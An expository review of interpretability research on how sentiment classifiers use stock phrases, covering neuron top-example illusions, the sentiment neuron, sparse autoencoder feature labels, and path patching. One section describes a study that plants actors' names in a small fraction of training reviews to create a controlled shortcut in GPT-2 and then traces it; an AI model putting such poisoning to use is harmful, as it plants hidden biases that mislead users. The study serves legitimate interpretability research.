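The ten sentences that activate a neuron most show only a tiny part of its behaviour. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a description based on a neuron's top sentences can change completely with the collection of texts. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for one neuron in BERT's last layer were questions about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and mostly began with dates. In novels, they described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

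To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how each set was chosen. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), and some were drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
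| Single neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random mixtures produced patterns just as often, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence scores very high in some direction, its close neighbours probably will too. Stock phrases seem especially likely to cause this problem. Reviews that share "waste of time" also tend to share an attitude and a style, so they could be the ten highest-scoring reviews for a neuron that is unrelated to the phrase.

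Even an accurate description of a neuron's highest-activating texts would leave out its weaker activations. If a neuron reaches 9 on "waste of time" and 5 on every other kind of criticism, its ten highest-activating texts would make it look like a phrase detector, even though it is active for all criticism. Testing for phrase neurons requires checking both whether the neuron is active whenever the phrase occurs and whether it is inactive otherwise.

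### Neurons that detect single words and short sequences

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used a test of this kind in *Neurons in Large Language Models* to study OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They looked at neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which alternate with attention in a transformer. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In OPT, an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off for which neurons count as active.

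Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it passed three checks on more than 5 million tokens of varied text:

1. Between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. Tokens that failed this check were dropped.
3. The remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

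The largest model had 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". These 5,351 neurons are a small minority, since a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. In some early layers, over 70% of the neurons were never active.

The study reports similar trends for sequences of two and three tokens. Larger models had more neurons specialised for particular sequences, and the gap between large and small models was wider than for single tokens. So a large model can have neurons that respond to a short phrase and little else. However, the published examples are all single words, and the study didn't look for review phrases.

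More than 80% of the token detectors wrote vectors into the residual stream that pointed away from the token they had detected. A neuron that detected "weather", for instance, made the next word more likely to be "patterns" or "conditions" and less likely to be "weather". Similarly, a neuron in a sentiment classifier that responds to "waste of time" need not push towards the negative label.

### The sentiment neuron

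The best-known neuron in this field came from a network that was not trained to classify sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and used the final state of its units as input to a linear classifier.

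For this classifier they added a term to the usual penalty:

total penalty = cross-entropy + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|),

where wᵢ is the weight on unit i and λ sets how much large weights cost. This addition, called L1 regularisation, drives the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) recounts that the classifier ended up using surprisingly few units, and that this led the researchers to one that tracked sentiment by itself.

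On IMDB, that unit's final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between them labelled 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. OpenAI concluded that the unit contained almost all of the sentiment signal.

The unit responds to more than strong words. Its value jumped at words such as "best" and "horrendous", but it also changed at the ends of sentences. In a remark that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral. By then the network apparently had enough context to determine the sentence's meaning.

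Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At +1, one review included "Highly recommended", and at −1, another ended "A waste of time and money". One value could therefore make the network produce several different stock phrases, which suggests that the unit represents polarity more generally. Fixing the unit did not fully control sentiment, since one of the negative samples opened with "Great little item". The experiment shows that the unit affects what the network writes, but it doesn't show what the unit responds to when the network reads.

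The network labelled 95.22% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly fewer than the 95.64% that Zhang and colleagues got by counting sequences of up to five words. Radford and colleagues suspected that their network relied mostly on the last few sentences of long reviews.

### Removing the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the classifier depended on the sentiment neuron. Using the original network, they trained linear classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the units except that neuron. The table gives accuracy in percent on SST, another set of film-review sentences (MR), product reviews (CR) and IMDB.

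| Units used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about 2.4% of such samples would include that neuron by chance, so the other units must carry a good deal of information about sentiment.

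These results don't show that the original classifier ignored the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to use the same information from other units. The classifier trained on all the units gave the neuron a very large weight, and its accuracy might have fallen sharply if they had switched the neuron off without retraining. The comparison with 100 units also makes it easier for the random samples to do well, because a classifier can average out the errors of many weak indicators. Although a retrained classifier can do the task without the sentiment neuron, that neuron alone achieved about 92% of the full network's improvement over guessing on SST, and 98% on IMDB.

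They also tested whether the end of a text had too much influence, by adding a word to the end of each test example. With "Wonderful" added, the classifier using all units labelled only 52.17% of SST sentences correctly, about what it would score by calling every sentence positive. With "Terrible", it got 72.16%. One word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy there from 92.28% to 50.30%.

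Adding "Wonderful" can make a sentence ambiguous, so some changed predictions may be defensible, but a human reader would hardly judge nearly every negative review to be positive as a result. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the units' values over the whole text instead of using the final state, accuracy on SST was 88.03% without an added word and about 89% with either one. The weakness therefore came mainly from using only the final state.

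Reviewers often finish with a set phrase such as "highly recommended", and a classifier that relies on the final state probably gives such a phrase more weight there than it would in the middle of a review. The experiment used single words and the full set of units, so it doesn't establish this for phrases or for the sentiment neuron itself. Neither study compared asserted with denied stock phrases, so it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the wording or the judgement.

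### From response to effect

Many researchers have since stopped treating single neurons as the basic units of a language model. The usual reason, given in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and one neuron responds to many unrelated things. The common alternative is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in the model's activations that are easier to interpret.

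In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this verdict came partly from looking at the wrong numbers. Earlier comparisons used the output of a feed-forward block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block, before the mixing, and needed about a hundredth as many components to account for the same behaviour. The 768 numbers that the BERT studies called neurons are also sums of contributions from many components, which may help explain why random mixtures of them looked just as meaningful.

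Their main test concerned grammar. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. For a pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in this way, they estimated each neuron's effect on the logit difference m as

effect = [ v(x) − v(x′) ] · ∂m/∂v,

where v is the neuron's activation. The first factor measures how much the neuron's response changes between the two inputs, and the second how much the output changes with the neuron. A neuron that detects a phrase but has no influence on the output gets a score near zero. They computed the second factor on a simplified version of the model that treats its curved functions as straight lines around the given input.

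They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average activations, and measured

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none).

For example, if the logit difference is 6 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged out and 5.5 with all but the chosen neurons averaged out, faithfulness is 0.9. A reverse test averages out only the chosen neurons, and a score near 0 means that the remaining neurons cannot replace them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score on both tests. The reverse test would expose a component like the sentiment neuron, which predicts the label well but has many substitutes.

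Single neurons sometimes had large effects too. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 cases. An automatic description based on the neuron's activations had linked it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing the neuron's strength showed how it affected the answer, which could not be seen from a description of the wording around its activations.

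None of these tasks involved sentiment, but the method would suit it. Each pair could contain the same stock phrase, asserted once and denied once, and the scores would then identify neurons that help the model distinguish the two uses. However, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Neurons and learned features may also differ less sharply than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using only a few active features at a time. Many of the features they learned each followed a single neuron of the original model.

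## What do sparse autoencoder features labelled as idioms or clichés respond to?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each feature. Some of these labels mention idioms or clichés, but at least one feature with such a label, in the language model GPT-2 small, probably responds to words such as "cliché" and "trope" rather than to stock phrases. A reviewer who uses those words is usually criticising the film.

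### Splitting activations into features

The autoencoder's input is x, the list of numbers that the model holds at one position in a text. It first computes an activation for every feature:

f = ReLU(Ex + b).

E is a table of weights, b is a list of fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild its input from the active features:

x̂ = Df + c.

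Each column of D is one feature's direction. The autoencoder multiplies it by the feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds another list of offsets, c. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use the common training penalty

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M),

where M is the number of features. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second charges for activity, in the same way that Radford and colleagues charged for large weights, so most features are inactive at any one position.

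Suppose x is (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are these directions, the offsets in b are −5, −5 and −0.5, and c is zero. Before the ReLU, the features score 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1 and (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.5 = 4.5, so only the third is active. The rebuilt input is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), and the squared error is 0.25. If λ is 0.2, the total penalty is 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15. Activating the first two features at 3 and 4 would rebuild x perfectly, but the total penalty would be higher, at 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore favours the single feature that matches the whole pattern.

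Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty on feature activity and keep only the k most active features at each position. Both versions are trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately with few active features. This training doesn't require a feature to match any concept that people have a word for.

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that an autoencoder may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A model could therefore represent an unusual idiom such as "can't act a lick" even if its autoencoder has no feature for it.

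### How a feature gets its label

The research group EleutherAI described a typical procedure for labelling features in July 2024. A program collects passages in which a feature is active and highlights the tokens on which it is active. A language model then reads the passages and writes a sentence about what they have in common.

The labelling model may also receive a list of promoted tokens, the ones that the feature makes the model more likely to write next. To find them, researchers multiply the feature's direction dᵢ by U, the table of weights that turns the final residual stream into one logit per token:

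effect on the logits = Udᵢ.

This calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it only approximates the feature's effect.

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that should predict where the feature is active. For a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Researchers can score a label in several ways:

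- Simulation: a language model uses the label to predict the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is correct.
- Generation: the model writes new passages from the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature.

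For detection, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activate the feature and 20 random ones that don't. The score is the average of the scoring model's success rates on the two sets. If the model used a label to accept 45 of the 50 and reject 16 of the 20, the label would score ½(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85.

Different scoring methods can give the same label very different scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature whose label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model marked the right tokens as correct when they were highlighted, but didn't identify the same passages without the highlighting. Another label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing also has a weakness, since EleutherAI found that the scoring model largely failed to identify incorrect highlighting.

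Labels written only from a feature's strongest examples tend to be too narrow, for the same reason that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly mislead researchers about it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labels had median accuracies of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, and often missed passages where the feature was only weakly active.

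Random passages also make detection too easy. Few will discuss clichés or contain an obvious one, so the labels "clichés" and "talk about clichés" could score similarly for the same feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test that adds passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active, and it has two language models score each other's labels. For a cliché feature, the most useful additions would be passages that are full of clichés but never discuss them.

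### The cliché feature in GPT-2

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, gives two automatic labels for feature 2372 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases or words related to overused terms or clichés", which could apply to a passage that uses a cliché, such as "at the end of the day". GPT-4o mini wrote "references to clichés and tropes in storytelling", which applies only to passages that discuss clichés.

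The promoted tokens fit the second label better. The top four are "clich", "tropes", "trope" and "cliché", and the top ten also include "stereotype", "Twist" and "pmwiki", which appears in the web addresses of TV Tropes, a site that catalogues storytelling conventions. People use these words to discuss clichés, but rarely in the clichés themselves.

Promoted tokens are evidence of what a feature adds to the output, which may differ from what activates it. Here the two are probably close, because GPT-2 uses the same weights to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that promotes "cliché" therefore also resembles the model's initial representation of that word. The feature also comes after only the first of GPT-2's twelve layers, when a word's representation has had little chance to change.

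EleutherAI took tokens that activated other GPT-2 features and placed each one among 19 random tokens. In the early layers, a substantial proportion of the features were still active, which also suggests that they respond to single tokens regardless of context. Such a feature could easily detect the word "cliché", but it would have to combine several ordinary words to recognise "at the end of the day" as overused.

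The feature's activation on three kinds of sentence would test this more directly:

- A cliché in use: "At the end of the day, love conquers all."
- A complaint about clichés: "The script is one cliché after another."
- Praise for avoiding them: "The script avoids every cliché of the genre."

A feature that detects clichés should be active on the first sentence, and one that detects the word should be active on the other two. A feature active only on the complaint would be closer to a detector of criticism.

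Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a sentiment classifier relies on stock phrases, and switches off a feature labelled "overused terms or clichés". If the feature actually detects complaints about clichés, switching it off removes legitimate evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The classifier's accuracy might fall, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on clichés.

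A feature from another model on Neuronpedia is labelled "clichés and common tropes". It raises the probability of "clichés", but also of "cheesy", "tacky" and "stereotypical", and lowers the probability of "beautifully". The feature seems to represent disapproval as well as the topic of clichés.

### Features for idioms themselves

Some features seem to respond to set phrases. Neuronpedia has one for Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, labelled "idiomatic phrases". A longer label gives "bang for your buck", "cherry on the cake" and "put your money where your mouth is" as examples. The feature promotes the token "proverbial", among others, which writers often insert into an idiom, as in "the proverbial cherry on the cake". The examples differ in sentiment, since "cherry on the cake" is usually favourable and "put your money where your mouth is" is a challenge. The feature is active on about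 0.019% of tokens, close to the 0.015% for the GPT-2 cliché feature, so rarity alone can't show whether a feature responds to idioms or to talk about clichés.

Neuronpedia gives feature 615 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small two labels, "phrases or sentences containing idiomatic expressions involving physical actions and reactions" and "expressions that describe criticism or negative judgment". These match the two explanations that researchers need to separate in a sentiment classifier. The tokens it promotes include "coffin", "bucket" and "shoulder", which could complete "a nail in the coffin", "a drop in the bucket" and "the cold shoulder". These idioms are mostly critical, so both labels may fit the examples that activate the feature most strongly. To choose between the labels, a researcher would need to test the feature on criticism without idioms and on idioms that don't criticise anything.

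Another GPT-2 feature, in layer 7, has a similar pair of labels on Neuronpedia. One describes metaphorical and idiomatic phrases in general, and the other limits them to "critique or commentary". The confusion between using and mentioning something also occurs in Neuronpedia's labels for a layer 2 feature, where one label concerns the word "phrase" and the other concerns repeated phrases.

Labels from newer models still conflict. A feature of Gemma 2 27B has four labels on Neuronpedia, each by a different model. GPT-5's label is for multiword idioms, especially those built around prepositions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's is for phrasal verbs about doing or accomplishing something, particularly with outward or forward movement, which would exclude "under our belt", one of the examples in o4-mini's label. Some labels on Neuronpedia, such as "repetitive phrases indicating frequency or universality",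 also have no score to help readers choose.

### An example label that is not a discovery

*Decoding Dark Matter* includes the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" as a sample answer in the instructions Muhamed and colleagues gave their labelling model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The label does not describe a real feature, so it is not evidence of what idiom features respond to.

The sample has three short passages with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" highlighted, and the same passages appear in EleutherAI's description of its labelling method. The features that Muhamed and colleagues list from their own autoencoders come from physics articles, with labels for things such as the digit "0" in citations, mathematical notation and commas. None of these features concerns idioms, so the sample is not evidence that a model has a feature for positive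 idioms.

### Features that miss what their label describes

A label may fit every passage that activates a feature and also fit passages that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1 mini a label, so an inaccurate label couldn't lower the score.

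Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that were too rare and those that often became inactive when the passages were shortened, leaving 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 in an automatic test. Among the well-labelled features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less.

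Human judges compared the originals with some of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79% of these new passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages. The low scores therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitations.

Most of the well-labelled features in this sample were fairly reliable, but the filtering had removed about four fifths of the original sample, including the rarest features. The removed features could easily include those for particular idioms. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got larger, which is a problem because researchers need large autoencoders to capture rare phrases.

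One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because algebra has its own feature. Similarly, a general feature for stock phrases might be inactive on "waste of time" if a narrower feature responded to complaints about wasted time. Switching off the general feature would then have no effect on how the classifier rated reviews containing that phrase, even if the classifier relied on the phrase.

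### What a feature does to the output

A label based on the passages that activate a feature doesn't establish what the feature does once it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined the weights instead. They identified the tokens that tend to activate each feature by comparing its input weights with the model's representations of input tokens, and the tokens it promotes by comparing its output direction with the weights that score output tokens.

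Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings, the model represented those tokens similarly, and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions by the output comparison. These percentages depend partly on the cut-offs, which were the median values for one layer of each model. A language model's judgments of the top tokens, made without access to the classification, matched it closely, with an average kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

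Liu and Deng then switched off some of the semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the passage that activated it most. The median change in the logit of the token most closely associated with the feature was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. It was only between 0.02 and 0.13 when they switched off other features of matching strength that were active at the same position. The promoted tokens were therefore a good guide to these features' effects.

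Failing the test does not show that the labels of the other three quarters are unreliable. The conditions favour features linked to variants of one word, such as "cliché" and "clichés", so the method is probably better at finding features for the word "cliché" than features for clichés themselves. A feature that responded perfectly to idioms might fail because it promoted words such as "coffin", "bucket" and "shoulder", which are not similar in spelling or meaning.

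*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes intervention scoring, which assesses how well a description of a feature fits the effects of changing that feature. This method can explain some features whose activating passages have no clear pattern.

### Autoencoders in text classifiers

Neuronpedia's features come from general language models, which may organise information differently from a network trained to label reviews. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, an autoencoder for classifiers. Its input is an activation from late in the network, taken at the single position where the classifier has gathered information about the whole text.

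ClassifSAE keeps the ten highest activations for each text and sets aside a small group of features for classification. A simple linear classifier learns to reproduce the original model's predicted label from that group alone, which pushes information relevant to the label into those features. The total penalty is

0.01 · L(rebuild) + 1 · L(class) + 0.01 · L(rate).

L(rebuild) is the error in rebuilding the activation, plus a small term that discourages permanently inactive features. L(class) is the cross-entropy penalty for failing to match the model's label. L(rate) penalises features that are active on more than 10% of the texts in a training batch. Without this penalty, many features were active on most texts and largely duplicated each other.

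Le Bail and colleagues tested seven language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on IMDB reviews, news topics, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They extracted 20 features for each combination and measured three things:

- Completeness: how often the prediction stays the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.
- Causal effect: among texts that activate a feature, how often the predicted label changes when the feature is set to zero.
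- Interpretability: how similar in meaning the texts that activate the same feature are, according to a separate network.

ClassifSAE left at least 95.9% of predictions unchanged, on average across the four datasets. The table compares its other results with those of a standard autoencoder and HI-Concept, a method that explicitly trains its features to affect predictions. The similarity score is the number of standard deviations above the average similarity between two texts from the same dataset.

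| Method | BERT: labels changed (%) | BERT: similarity | Llama: labels changed (%) | Llama: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 29.66 | 0.18 | 7.30 | 0.10 |
| Standard autoencoder | 2.04 | 0.31 | 16.03 | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.86 | 0.45 | 17.56 | 0.37 |

Of these three methods, ClassifSAE produced features whose activating texts were the most similar to one another in all seven models, though a fourth method, ConceptSHAP, scored slightly higher on Llama (0.39). HI-Concept's features had larger effects on the label than ClassifSAE's in every model except Llama. A feature with a clear theme therefore does not necessarily have a large effect on the prediction.

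The study includes film reviews but doesn't identify a feature for a set phrase in them. It describes individual features for news and tweets, using word clouds of the most distinctive single words in the texts that activate each feature. A word cloud would split "waste of time" into separate words even if the feature responded only to the whole phrase.

A phrase feature might also get a low similarity score because two long IMDB reviews that both contain "waste of time" may discuss unrelated films. A genre feature could easily score higher.

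*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that is better suited to finding phrases because its autoencoder analyses every token. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active at each token. For each feature, the tool counts the labels the classifier gave to the texts that activate it and how many of those labels were wrong. Users can then look for features that often accompany a particular error, such as labelling a technology article as business news.

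Kerrigan and colleagues applied SAEfarer to a BERT classifier of news topics. Five doctoral students each explored it for half an hour. They generally liked the rankings, but some found features that they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own examples. The features the study illustrates include ones for sports scores, Nintendo consoles, hostages, nuclear weapons and emotions about finance. None concerns stock phrases from reviews, as one would expect from a news classifier.

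The weaker activations were less consistent. One feature's strongest examples were all about the Space Shuttle, but it was also active on "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. A feature for "over the moon" could similarly activate on a sentence about a spacecraft. SAEfarer's rankings measure only correlation, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature that often accompanies an error may not cause it.

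The feature labels closest to review phrases come from general language models, which weren't trained to classify sentiment. On Neuronpedia, one Llama 3.1 8B feature is labelled "phrases related to recommendations and product ratings", and two GPT-2 small features are labelled "phrases related to product features and reviews" and "product or service ratings". These labels are broad enough to cover "highly recommended", a star rating or an ordinary product description. Even if one of these features reliably detected "highly recommended", a classifier would still have to carry that information from the phrase to the position where it makes its prediction.

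## How do attention heads carry a phrase to the predicted label?

In a transformer, only attention heads can move information from one position in a text to another, so they must carry whatever a classifier has computed about a phrase such as "waste of time" to the position where it predicts the label. Researchers have traced parts of how this happens using actor names, idioms and sentiment words.

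### Dividing the logit difference among components

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head or feed-forward block contributed to the label. Let u₊ and u₋ be the lists of weights that turn the stream's final state into the logits for the positive and negative labels. If a component adds the list of numbers a, its contribution to the logit difference is

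LD(a) = a · (u₊ − u₋).

For example, if u₊ − u₋ is (1, −1) and a head adds (−0.5, 1.5), the head contributes −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, which favours the negative label. This calculation is called direct logit attribution. The network rescales the final state before it computes the logits, so these contributions are only relative unless the researcher applies the same rescaling.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final state. An early-layer head that connects "waste" with "time" could score close to zero, even if every later step depended on it. The score also doesn't show which words caused the head to add what it did.

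### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to fill these gaps. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In ordinary patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation and lets the change spread through the rest of the network. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the final state or the input to another head. The procedure is as follows:

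1. Run the network on the original text and on a counterfactual text, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original text again. Give the sending head its activation from the counterfactual text, hold all other heads at their original activations, and recompute the feed-forward blocks.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original text once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Everything after the receiver runs normally.

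The effect of the path is

LD(original run) − LD(patched run).

Suppose a favourable review mentions an actor whose name the network associates with bad reviews, and the logit difference is −1, whereas with a neutral name it would be 3. If patching the path from one head to the final state raises it from −1 to 1, that path carries half of the name's effect.

Once researchers know which heads affect the output directly, they can treat those heads as receivers and look for the components that feed them. Repeating this step traces the path back towards the input words. According to *APP* (2025), path patching is still among the most widely used methods for this kind of search, but it requires a lot of computation, and automated searches can give noisy results.

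Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, including three in the later layers that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Switching off these three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A head can therefore matter in normal use even if the network does well without it.

### Planted actor names

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used path patching on a sentiment classifier. To create a shortcut whose effect they could control, they inserted actors' names into IMDB reviews. They chose the actors arbitrarily, putting one name, such as Morgan Freeman, in positive training reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, in negative ones.

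The researchers cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 of these texts. The prompt listed "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and the prediction was whichever letter had the higher logit at the last position. They tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: one with the original actor's name, one with the name that had been planted in positive reviews, and one with the name that had been planted in negative reviews.

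The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of four networks with different pairs of actors when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name.

| Test reviews | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The main measure is the average loss of accuracy when the name contradicts the review:

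½ [ (84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4) ] ≈ 33 percentage points.

The paper gives its default frequency as 0.03% in one place, but the 72 reviews it reports are about 0.3% of the training set.

A few dozen reviews were enough to teach the network a strong shortcut, though its strength depended on the name. Accuracy on negative reviews fell by between 24 points, with Morgan Freeman, and 51 points, with Meryl Streep. When only 0.1% of training reviews contained a planted name, two of the four positive names lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points, and the other two by less than one point. When 1% did, the networks correctly labelled at most 7.3% of the negative reviews that contained a positive name.

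Shortcuts that were only partly reliable also lowered accuracy. At a frequency of 0.1%, names that appeared with their usual label 80% of the time lowered it by 4 points. Stock phrases are imperfect predictors too, so this result is more relevant to them than the results for names that always had the same label.

### From the name to the label

To find how the name affects the label, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews that contained the name from negative reviews. They created counterfactual texts by replacing the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve heads each, both numbered from 0 to 11. Head 2 in layer 11, written 11.2, had by far the largest direct effect on the label, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. No feed-forward block had a substantial direct effect.

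Eshuijs and colleagues call these three the label heads. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and what it added to the final state also favoured the associated label more strongly.

They then ran path patching again with the label heads as receivers. This time the feed-forward blocks mattered, mainly the one in the first layer. They propose that these blocks add learned associations to the residual stream at the name's position. The label heads then take this information from there and add a vector at the last position that changes the prediction.

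As a check, Eshuijs and colleagues ran reviews with neutral names but patched in the planted name's activations along this route only. On positive reviews, the planted name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%, and patching lowered it to 72.1%. On negative reviews, where the name agreed with the correct label, the name raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.8%, and patching raised it to 83.6%. They calculate that the route reproduced 57% of the first effect and 69% of the second, so the rest must have reached the label in other ways.

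The pattern held in their other networks, but the heads varied. Head 11.2 was among the top three for each of the other three pairs of actors. In the same test, it was not among the top three in any of five networks trained with the names Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler at different frequencies. All the leading heads were in layers 9 to 11. When the names were rarer in training, the effect was spread over more components, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones.

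Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy names when the usual heads are turned off. Three of these have the same numbers as the three label heads. Neither study mentions this overlap, and it may be a coincidence. But fine-tuning could have reused heads that already processed names. If so, a classifier might use different heads for stock phrases.

### Switching off the label heads

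Eshuijs and colleagues also switched off the heads that contributed most to the logit difference. This reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a contradictory name from 30 points to 6. The loss fell from 19.6 points to 0.8 for positive reviews and from 40.9 to 11.3 for negative ones, so a considerable part of the shortcut remained for negative reviews.

Accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed, falling by 0.3 points on positive reviews and rising by 0.6 on negative ones. If these heads had also been the main route for phrases such as "waste of time", switching them off should have reduced accuracy more. Either ordinary evaluative language reached the label by another route, or other heads compensated, as they did in the experiment with Mary and John. The overall accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

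### Scoring words through the heads

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) turns these findings into a method for scoring words. It first selects the heads whose output has a large effect on the logit difference at the last position. It then divides each head's contribution among the words it attended to:

HTA(word i) = Σ over selected heads of Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW).

Aᵢ is the attention the head gives to word i from the last position. xᵢ is the residual stream at that word just before the head's layer, and W is the head's weight matrix, which converts xᵢ into what the head would add if it attended only to word i. A word gets a high score only if the head attends to it and the information at that word favours one of the labels.

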